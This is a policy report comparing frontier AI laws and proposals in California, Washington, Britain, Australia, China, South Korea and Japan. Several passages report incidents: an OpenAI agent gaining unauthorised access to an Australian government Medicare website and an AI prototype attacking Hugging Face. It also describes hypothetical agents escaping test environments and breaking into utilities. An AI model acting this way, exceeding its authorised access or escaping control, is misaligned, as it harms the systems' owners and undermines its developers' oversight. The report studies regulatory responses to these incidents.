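OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and raised concerns about SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed it. The company said it preferred a federal law but that AI would not stop developing while federal lawmakers looked for a consensus, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Anthropic also praised the working group's approach and the bill's reliance on disclosure rather than detailed technical rules.

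By August 2026 OpenAI was asking California to make the state's AI law stricter (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). It made the request about a month after revealing the Hugging Face attack (Fortune, 2026).

The law was much easier to comply with than SB 1047 would have been, and most of the large developers already published a safety framework before it took effect. For them, a legal duty mainly binds competitors that would otherwise do less. A moderate state law also gives the companies a text to recommend to Congress, which might otherwise write a harsher one.

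OpenAI also had a more immediate reason for its proposal, because it was already promising better monitoring of its models in testing. If a law required everyone to do this, OpenAI would have to do relatively little extra, and the law might repair some of the damage to its reputation. In July, California's law did not require developers to monitor models in testing, so the proposal addressed a gap even if it also served OpenAI's interests.

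The companies' influence is clearest in what the law leaves out. They helped defeat SB 1047, and the industry's resistance softened SB 53 before any large developer supported it. Wiener defended the result to KQED, saying that he had worked hard with Newsom on a "meaningful and impactful" bill that the governor would sign, and that the work was not finished. If a stricter bill had met a second veto, California would have had no frontier AI law.

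### Washington's attempts to override the states

The US Constitution makes valid federal law superior to state law, so Congress could pass a statute that overrides SB 53. A federal agency can override state law only within the powers Congress has given it. The president can direct federal agencies and lawyers, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried all three routes. In mid-2025 Congress debated a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Fisher Phillips reported. The Senate removed it from a budget bill that July by 99 votes to 1. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, opened an inquiry into using its own powers against state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes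 FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). The commission is in a weak position because Congress gave it authority over communications networks, which have little to do with a duty to publish a safety framework.

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, partly on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. The commerce argument has some merit, since nearly every frontier model is used across state borders. But SB 53 treats developers from California and elsewhere alike, and courts are usually reluctant to strike down a state law that doesn't favour local businesses.

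Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to pass no AI safety law and tell the states not to pass one either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 53 has stayed in force, and in late November Tam still expected New York's law to take effect on time. The most serious threat to the state laws is now a federal statute, such as the package in Congress that would override some of them.

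A clause reproduced by Counsel Stack lets California's Office of Emergency Services recognise a federal incident-reporting rule that is about as strict as the state's own. A developer could then report under the federal rule alone, but would be breaking California law if it failed to do so. In September 2026, Bonta and attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate large AI models, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Many state officials therefore want federal rules, provided that the federal government does not simply abolish the states' own.

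### Fifty laws, or one law copied

Opponents of state regulation say that developers cannot reasonably follow 50 different sets of rules for a product they sell everywhere. The working group acknowledged this concern, noting that state legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024 alone, and advised California to align its standards with those of other governments.

The states have mostly aligned their frontier safety laws. Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical words, and that California and New York use the same thresholds for compute and revenue. The federal FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a framework, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), which is almost the wording of California's SB 53. A company can probably write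 one framework for all of them, use New York's shorter deadline everywhere and hire one auditor for Illinois. This takes some extra work, but the companies covered have revenue of more than half a billion dollars a year. The complaint that conflicting state laws are a burden applies more to the many other state AI laws, on subjects from hiring software to chatbots, which differ more and affect smaller firms.

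The other states also copied California's mistakes. The definition that let the Hugging Face attack go unreported is now in three state laws, so three legislatures would have to correct it. If only one does, the laws will start to diverge and the companies' complaint will become more reasonable. The thresholds may diverge too. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change them, according to Inside Global Tech (2025), and that advice will not bind New York or Illinois.

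## Why does Britain have an institute but no frontier AI law, and what is Australia doing?

Britain has an AI institute because ministers could create one without asking Parliament, but it has no frontier AI law because three successive prime ministers have decided to wait. The Labour Party promised binding rules in 2024, but by early December 2026 its government had neither introduced nor announced a frontier AI bill. Australia has moved faster since an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. It has promised a law and a regulator but has not yet published a draft.

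### The promise of 2024

A week before the Bletchley summit in 2023, Rishi Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand", according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. He wanted the government to build its own expertise first. That position was reasonable in 2023 but has weakened every year, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) has been testing frontier models since early 2024.

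Sunak's government left AI to about 90 existing regulators. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI, said in the New Statesman's *Does the UK need an AI Act?* (2025) that this was always meant to be a stopgap.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its planned legislation, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

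No bill followed, and by June 2025 the New Statesman was arguing that Prime Minister Keir Starmer and Technology Secretary Peter Kyle were copying the lighter American approach. That December, more than 100 parliamentarians called for tighter rules in a campaign run by ControlAI, a group that wants to ban superintelligence. The technology department replied that AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep up with the technology, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

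From within the Labour Party, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), which supported the promised law, instead blamed the delay on "competing priorities". The two explanations don't fit together well. If the existing rules were good enough, Labour had no need to promise new ones, and if they weren't, the government was knowingly leaving a gap.

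One of the competing priorities was probably investment. Starmer was counting on AI to help the economy grow, and ministers wanted companies to build data centres in Britain, which gave the government a reason to put off a bill those companies might dislike. In 2026 OpenAI pulled out of one of the first big projects, citing regulation and high energy costs, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, disputed that Britain's rules and electricity prices were prohibitive.

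### A new prime minister and the same answer

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, and promptly abolished the technology department. Most of its work went to an enlarged business department and some to the culture department, while several AI functions moved to a new department at the centre of government, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026). In September ministers admitted that parts of the old department still hadn't been reassigned (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). The reorganisation can't explain why Britain passed no frontier AI law in the previous two years, but a bill needs a settled team of officials to write it.

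Burnham also made Narayan the first AI minister to attend Cabinet. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, Narayan told Reuters in August that ministers would consider regulation if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. He added that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. Within weeks, Anthropic released a model without letting AISI test it first. Narayan had not said how badly the voluntary arrangements would have to fail before he legislated, so it was impossible to tell whether this release was enough.

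At the Labour Party conference that autumn, Narayan claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

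Breese reports that John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains a model in Britain on unlicensed books or pictures may be infringing copyright, but this usually leads to a lawsuit from the owners, not a criminal charge. A developer that pays for licences can train any model it likes.

Narayan's argument also has little to do with safety. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which develops an image generator, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any training had happened in Britain. A ban on training in Britain would not have stopped that model, and it would not stop a dangerous model trained in Texas and sold to British customers over the internet.

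Ministers have one relevant power, under the Crime and Policing Act 2026, to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Rough noted in October that they had not used it. Such regulations are usually quicker to make than a new act, but a power aimed at illegal content is probably too narrow to support a duty to submit models for testing or to report an escape.

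The only bill on the subject is the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted and Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. It would ban any AI system able to cause serious damage to national security by neutralising or getting around "relevant human authorities", according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could help somebody build such a system.

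The monitoring is the more practical part, since officials can count chips more easily than prove that an unfinished model could subvert a government. But bills from individual MPs rarely become law. This one had no government backing and was due for its first real debate on 13 November, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The government had also recently rejected a milder idea, a "kill switch" for turning off a model in an emergency.

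### The human rights committee's bill

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament. On 14 September 2026 the committee published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, which calls for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

The committee mainly complains that British law mostly applies once somebody uses an AI system. A council that uses a biased model to assess benefit claims may be breaking the law, while the company that built the model may not be. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee points out that no regulator can test a system before its release or block it.

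Like the EU's AI Act, the proposed bill would place heavier duties on riskier systems and ban some uses, such as subliminal manipulation. The committee also wants to prohibit developing very powerful systems such as superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. However, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that the privacy problems, though complex, were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

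A comprehensive bill would protect people from harms they already face, including discrimination and decisions they can't challenge. However, it would also be long, and every industry that uses AI would want a say in it. Giving different rules separate start dates might get around this. In the EU, that allowed the rules for frontier developers to start on time even though the rules for hiring and credit software slipped by 16 months.

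### The ten gaps

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its inquiry into AI security risks on 13 October with frontier models. It questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then put their evidence directly to current representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its notice, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

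The former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons for staff to keep quiet. The companies said they would not release unsafe models. But the committee found that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

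The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. It asks for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and identifies ten gaps in Britain's safeguards:

| Gap | What the committee recommends |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harm or risk | Ministers decide what risks society should accept, with evidence from AISI, and answer to Parliament |
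| No legal power to get access to models | Developers of designated high-risk systems give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent check on safety claims | A new regulator can require one |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
| No required safety evidence before release | Independent scrutiny of safety assessments before deployment, and a new assessment after any major change |
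| No mandatory incident reporting | Developers report incidents and near misses |
| No power to halt deployment | The regulator can delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service if nobody can control its risks |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards for these models, and cooperation with other countries on high-risk releases |
| Poor routes to redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain, and criminal offences for harmful misuse |
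| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

The gaps in access, reporting and the power to halt releases are probably the most important, because the other safeguards depend on them. Officials can't check a developer's claims about a model without access to it, and they can only object to a bad result if they don't have the power to stop the release.

The committee wants AISI to have a legal right of access to models, instead of relying on companies' voluntary cooperation. It praises AISI's work but notes that cooperation does not guarantee early access to a model, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether the model is safe. A legal right would have strengthened AISI's position in September, although it would not have overruled the White House.

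Britain has no rule that requires a developer to tell the government when a model escapes. The committee's inclusion of near misses is significant. Suppose an agent escapes its test environment and a monitor cuts it off a minute later. California's law would probably not require a report because nobody was harmed, but other developers might have the same weakness and could fix it if they heard about the escape.

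The most ambitious proposal is the power to pause a company's training runs, which seems to go further than the EU's powers to restrict or recall a model on the market. It would matter most for Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and much less for a company that trains its models abroad.

The regulator would be separate from AISI. The supporter of a ban had proposed in LabourList the previous December that AISI do the job, because it already had the experts. A separate regulator would make it easier for developers to keep talking frankly to AISI's testers, but the two bodies would compete for the same few specialists. The committee itself warns that the government can't manage AI safety without the right skills.

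The committee presents all this as good for business. It calculates from OECD productivity estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years if people trust the technology enough to use it. That figure uses the top of the estimated range, in which AI adds between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The calculation does not show that a safety law would increase adoption.

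Ministers don't have to follow the report, but it is harder for them to dismiss because seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing party. By convention the government replies to such reports within two months, so its reply is due around mid-January 2027.

### What ministers have offered since October

On 12 October Narayan promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". He told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control, but he did not announce a law to stop them.

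The government offered to look at changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords. The Cabinet Office said these could include reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and better protection for hospitals and utilities against AI systems that evade human oversight. Officials would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services.

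Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that ministers had only promised to consider, explore or look at these measures. She found no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on AI developers. She said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that even the reporting rule might apply only to the victims of an incident.

To illustrate her last point, suppose a developer loses control of an agent during a test and the agent breaks into a British water company. The bill requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, so the water company would have to tell the authorities what it had seen on its own network. The developer would know which model was responsible, what else it had attacked and whether it was still running, but would not have to report any of this unless ministers changed the bill.

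Burnham went further on 30 November, when he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who chair other committees, that he would chair a new AI Cabinet Committee. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the government will also pass the cyber bill and amend it to require a review of whether the new rules should cover government services. The Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence.

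A Cabinet committee brings ministers together to settle government policy. This one could be useful now that the technology department has been abolished, because somebody has to decide which department would be responsible for a frontier AI bill. But it can't give orders to companies. Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations, which they can decline.

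Downing Street's account of Burnham's plans includes no frontier AI bill. Burnham has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. The government has not formally dropped its manifesto promise, which is now more than two years old.

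### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that reports statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public about three months later, on 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate.

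Albanese's department then led a rapid cross-agency review of the incident. Meanwhile, a parliamentary committee on AI that was already gathering evidence sent him advice in a letter on 12 October, ahead of its full report, which was due at the end of November.

Some of the rapid review's 18 recommendations aim to identify problems sooner. The review asked the government to consider mandatory reporting of cyber incidents involving agents and "misaligned behaviour", when a model acts against its developer's intentions. It also suggested considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct.

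Another recommendation was to explore "limited use" protections, which restrict how the government can use what a company tells it about an incident. Without them, a company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible, since its report could become evidence against it. If the protections are too broad, a careless company could report an incident mainly to make itself harder to prosecute. A sensible compromise might protect the report but let investigators use anything they find independently.

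### Australia's six duties

On 10 November, 48 days after Albanese disclosed the incident, his government announced it would legislate. The rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. According to Piper Alderman, an Australian law firm, each of the six proposed duties reflects a recommendation in the parliamentary committee's letter.

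| Proposed duty | What the government has yet to decide |
|---|---|
| Keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment | Which companies count as frontier developers |
| Identify and manage serious risks | What makes a risk "serious" |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | How much evaluators can see, and how to protect trade secrets |
| Notify the government of incidents rapidly | What counts as an incident, and how fast is "rapidly" |
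| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | What a framework must contain |
| Respond to updated standards as technology changes | How the government will update them |

The government describes frontier AI only as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". It could turn this into a legal test based on training compute, capability or revenue. It also hasn't said how large the penalties will be, whether directors could be personally liable or when the duties will start.

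The compute threshold that California and New York share would be the easiest for Australia to adopt, because developers already have to know whether they exceed it. But if Australia also copied their definition of an incident, its law might not cover the case that prompted it, in which an agent got into a statistics website without injuring anyone or causing much damage. California's law did not require OpenAI to disclose that kind of incident.

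Australia's plan would close several of the gaps the British committee identified, including those on independent evaluation and incident reporting. It would also cover models during development. But the announcement does not mention a power to halt a release, and it does not deal with liability or whistleblowers.

### Why Australia moved first

The company responsible for Australia's incident was identifiable. Its own agent had entered a government system and the public heard about it months later, so a law aimed at the company was the natural response.

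Britain's equivalent was a cyberattack in late November on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though officials had not yet worked out who they were. He told MPs that there was no evidence that personal data had been stolen and that payments were continuing, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. An attack by unidentified people using unidentified tools is a reason to improve defences, and Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber security.

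Burnham had other reasons for concern. The Straits Times reports that Britain suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and AISI's directors had just warned him that AI could outpace human control. Tom Ough of the website UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it took both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". Burnham admitted he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet.

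Britain also has more to lose than Australia from a quarrel with the developers. AISI sees most Western frontier models before release because companies choose to share them, and ministers may fear that a law would make the companies less willing to do so. Australia had no comparable access to protect. AISI's success may therefore have made legislation look less urgent and riskier. Narayan boasted in August about Britain's unique access, which at least shows how highly he valued it.

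### Legislating alone

The Commons committee acknowledges that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. They are also outside Australia's. If either country made its rules too demanding, a developer could release its next model there late or not at all. Hospitals and businesses would lose a useful product, and defenders might lose a tool for finding security flaws while attackers abroad could still use it.

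Open-weight models are even harder to regulate, since no regulator can recall them. Narayan argued in October that because developers distribute increasingly capable models openly, no country can be "an isolated island".

The US government might also object to a British law. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, according to the Associated Press. US officials have already asked American companies to hold models back from AISI, and they could do so again if they disliked the law.

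These are good arguments against relying on a national power to halt training or release, but they are much weaker against a duty to report incidents. OpenAI could have told Australia, without changing how it trains its models, that one of them had entered a government website. A large developer is unlikely to leave a rich country's market to avoid reporting an incident within 72 hours, especially when New York will soon require much the same.

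If Britain or Australia passed a law, it would be joining the EU and California, which already have binding rules for the same companies. A new law with similar definitions and deadlines would add little to those companies' costs. The Commons committee supports an international convention but insists that pursuing one must not delay safeguards at home.

The law's reach will depend largely on what Australia means by a company that wishes to "operate" there. OpenAI has Australian customers, so the threat of losing them gives the government some influence over it. A developer with no business in Australia could fall outside the law, even if its AI agent broke into an Australian hospital's computer systems.

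## How have China, South Korea and Japan approached the same problem?

China, South Korea and Japan all have AI rules in force, but none appears to have penalised a developer over a frontier risk. China acted first, with binding rules mostly about what chatbots write. South Korea is the only one of the three with a legal safety duty for the most powerful models, and when the duty took effect, its government believed that no existing model met the criteria. Japan's law has no penalties.

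### China: one kind of service at a time

China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put one on its work plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it off the plan for 2025. Instead, government agencies write rules for particular services. The most important agency is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet.

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and took comments until 10 May. It adopted the final text on 23 May and issued it with six other agencies on 10 July, according to its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures took effect on 15 August, about four months after the draft appeared. Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*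 describes them as China's first binding regulation on generative AI.

The consultation was short, but the text changed a good deal. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate and retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. The final version requires "effective measures" to improve the data and sets no retraining deadline. It also exempts systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, so it wouldn't cover an internal prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

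A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China must usually assess the chatbot's security itself and file the results. Under a standard from February 2024, it needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When testers sample 1,000 of them, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, and the model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The company sends the results to the agency's provincial office, which can run its own tests, and the national office makes the final decision. The process is formally a filing, but it works much like a licence because companies generally wait for approval before they launch. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it.

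Chinese officials therefore have the power over releases that Britain's AI Security Institute lacks, but they use it mainly to control content. The standard lists 31 risks, most of which concern politics, discrimination, commercial secrets or personal rights. A model that avoids banned political topics could probably pass even if it were very good at breaking into computer networks.

China's later rules have changed little. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated content. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks but sets no new safety test for developers. The government's clearest statements on weapons and loss of control are in the AI Safety Governance Framework, voluntary guidance whose second version came out in September 2025.

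### China's voluntary frameworks and its institute

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous behaviour and setting up safety teams. The commitments resemble those American companies made to the White House in 2023, and no regulator enforces either set.

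The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published the most detailed Chinese document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, in July 2025. It sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. If it crosses a "red line", the developer should stop developing or releasing it.

The laboratory then tested leading models in seven areas, including biological weapons, self-replication and deception. It found that none crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion. It couldn't rule out that most also crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. The framework is at least as specific as many Western ones, but other developers can ignore it. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments was among the twelve that had published safety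 frameworks by December 2025.

China's counterpart to the AI institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 around the time of the Paris summit. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and mostly represents Chinese safety research abroad. It doesn't decide which models companies may launch. Experts influence the binding rules through consultations and the committee that writes the technical standards, where companies and research institutes do much of the drafting. China already has researchers who test for frontier risks and a regulator with power over releases. Adding some of the researchers' tests to the filing process would give China a binding frontier safeguard fairly quickly, perhaps without a new law.

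Almost all the enforcement that the agency publicises concerns content and unregistered services. In a campaign in spring 2025, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products. There is no public sign that it penalised anyone in 2026 because a model could help make a weapon or had escaped control.

### South Korea: one law for everything

South Korea's AI Basic Act combines support for the industry with safety rules. Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that legislators merged 19 bills into one, which a National Assembly committee approved unanimously on 26 November 2024 and the full Assembly passed on 26 December. The government enacted it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Mok's *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (2026) suggests that politicians caught an "AI safety bug" from hosting the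 Seoul summit.

The Assembly left many of the details to an enforcement decree, a form of secondary legislation. The science and technology ministry took public comments on its draft from 12 November to 22 December 2025. Two days later it said it would finalise the decree largely as drafted, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). An earlier version had been available since September, so critics had more time than these dates suggest, but the last round of comments probably had little effect.

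South Korea's AI Basic Act regulates three kinds of AI. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI and label realistic fakes. "High-impact" systems, used in areas such as healthcare, nuclear safety and lending, need human oversight and a plan for managing risks. "High-performance" systems are the closest to frontier AI. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists three criteria for them: more than 10^26 operations of training compute, state-of-the-art technology, and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights.

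A developer whose model meets these criteria must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life. The developer must also set up a risk management system and send the results to the minister, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). The ministry's draft safety notice added incident management and reporting deadlines, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

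But in January 2026 the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The compute threshold, which is the same as California's, doesn't explain this by itself, because Epoch AI had estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about five times that amount. Either the other criteria excluded such models or the ministry didn't accept outside estimates.

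The government also said that no Korean service yet counted as high-impact, because it took that category to cover only fully automated systems. Two of the Act's three sets of duties therefore applied to almost no one when they took effect.

### A small fine, and not yet

The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won (about $20,300), roughly a fiftieth of the maximum for one violation in California. A foreign company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won must appoint a representative in Korea, and for a company of that size the maximum fine would be 0.003% of revenue. The Korea Herald reports that the ministry can fine a company only after it has ignored an order to correct a problem, but Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists other grounds, including failure to appoint a representative. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service, which would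 be a serious penalty for a popular chatbot, but a company that defied the order would risk only the same fine.

The ministry refused to suspend the Act's duties but promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will generally not investigate or fine anyone except in cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. The first ordinary fine therefore can't come before 22 January 2027, almost 25 months after the Assembly passed the Act, and the government may extend the grace period. According to ministry documents quoted in IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, the aim is an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

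In 2026 the ministry advised companies instead of enforcing the Act. By late September its help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about transparency, according to 조's *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (2026). Only about ten companies had asked the ministry to confirm whether their systems were high-impact, according to 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026). The ministry hopes to publish clearer guidelines in January 2027, when the first year of the grace period ends.

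Civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry groups said it would hurt competitiveness, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*. In a survey of 101 AI start-ups that Mok cites, 98% had no system for complying. On frontier AI, the civil society groups have the better case, since a duty that applies to no known model requires nothing of developers. The start-ups' complaint is mostly about labelling and high-impact systems, where a small company can struggle to work out whether the law applies.

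At a policy seminar in November, lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to decide who gets a loan (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The bank's customers receive loans, not AI, so it could argue that it doesn't "provide" AI and has no duties under South Korea's AI Basic Act. Kang wants the government to rule this reading out. A frontier developer could try the same argument about a prototype that it uses only internally.

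### Korean experts and the next amendments

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, before the Assembly passed the Act, and Article 12 now gives it a legal basis. It evaluates AI safety and can advise the ministry, which keeps the power to give orders. This legal basis does not by itself give the institute a right to see unreleased models.

Experts had a more visible role in the voluntary national ethics principles that South Korea's government adopted in 2026. A working group and a panel of advisers began drafting them in December 2025 and published a draft on 29 May. The government then received 153 comments and held a public debate before approving the final text, according to OhmyNews' *배경훈 "기술 혁신과 책임 조화 이루는 AI 생태계 조성"*.

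South Korean legislators are already trying to amend the AI Basic Act. They introduced nine bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety, whether or not they currently count as high-impact. Another would make companies decide in advance what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

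South Korea's government is more cautious about new legislation. On 6 November its national AI strategy committee decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones and to clarify companies' duties instead of adding to them, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. It allowed for quick legislation if AI misuse starts to endanger people's lives or basic rights and existing laws are inadequate. It also approved a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to identify ten improvements to the national AI plan. Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister in charge, says South Korea is in no position to slow down.

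### Japan: a duty to cooperate

Japan moved from expert advice to a statute faster than South Korea or California. A government study group published its interim report on 4 February 2025, and the cabinet sent a bill to parliament 24 days later. Japan promulgated the AI Promotion Act on 4 June, according to Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025), and the Act was fully in force by 1 September. The process was fast partly because the Act requires very little of companies, so they had little reason to oppose it.

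Article 7 requires businesses using AI to cooperate with the government's AI measures. Under Article 16, officials investigate cases of harm and give companies guidance, according to Oh-Ebashi (2025).

If a developer's AI agent broke into a Japanese hospital's computers, officials could ask the developer what happened and advise it to isolate its test machines. If the developer refused, they could repeat the advice and publish information about the case, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. Under the Act, they couldn't fine the developer or order it to withdraw the model. Public criticism might persuade a company with many Japanese customers to comply, but a foreign developer with none could ignore it.

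Other Japanese laws still apply, including those on personal data and negligence. The government also publishes detailed guidelines for businesses, and Law.asia expects courts to increasingly treat compliance with them as evidence of reasonable care. If the guidelines recommended isolating test machines, the hospital could cite them when it sued. The voluntary guidelines would then have some legal force, but only after someone had been harmed and a judge had accepted the argument.

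Japan's government has mostly made requests of companies so far. In October 2025 it asked OpenAI to stop its video generator Sora 2 from copying Japanese characters, and in January 2026 it asked X to prevent the chatbot Grok from making sexualised images of real people. Neither request was about a frontier risk, and there is no sign that any company has faced a formal sanction under the Act.

Japan's prime minister heads an AI headquarters made up of the whole cabinet and appoints a team of academics to advise it, according to White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*. Japan's AI Safety Institute, set up in February 2024 inside a public technology agency, develops test methods and guidance, according to Morrison Foerster. The institute has no power to make companies hand over a model. The company blog TIMEWELL reports that the government plans to expand the institute to about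 200 staff, and that the business guidelines explicitly addressed AI agents for the first time in March 2026.

### Speed, scope and scrutiny

| | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| From first text to full effect | 4 months (draft measures) | 14 months (merged bill) | 6 months (bill) |
| Rules on frontier risks | Voluntary frameworks | Legal duty, but no model met the criteria in January 2026 | Guidance |
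| Strongest consequence | Officials can block or suspend a service | Suspension order, backed by a fine of up to 30 million won | Public disclosure |
| Known enforcement in 2026 on frontier risks | None | None | None |

China's agency can act quickly because it doesn't need a legislature's vote, and it can tighten technical standards even faster. However, it doesn't publish its assessments of individual models, so outsiders can't tell how strict they are or whether officials have missed a danger. Chinese companies also have less chance than Korean ones of challenging a decision publicly.

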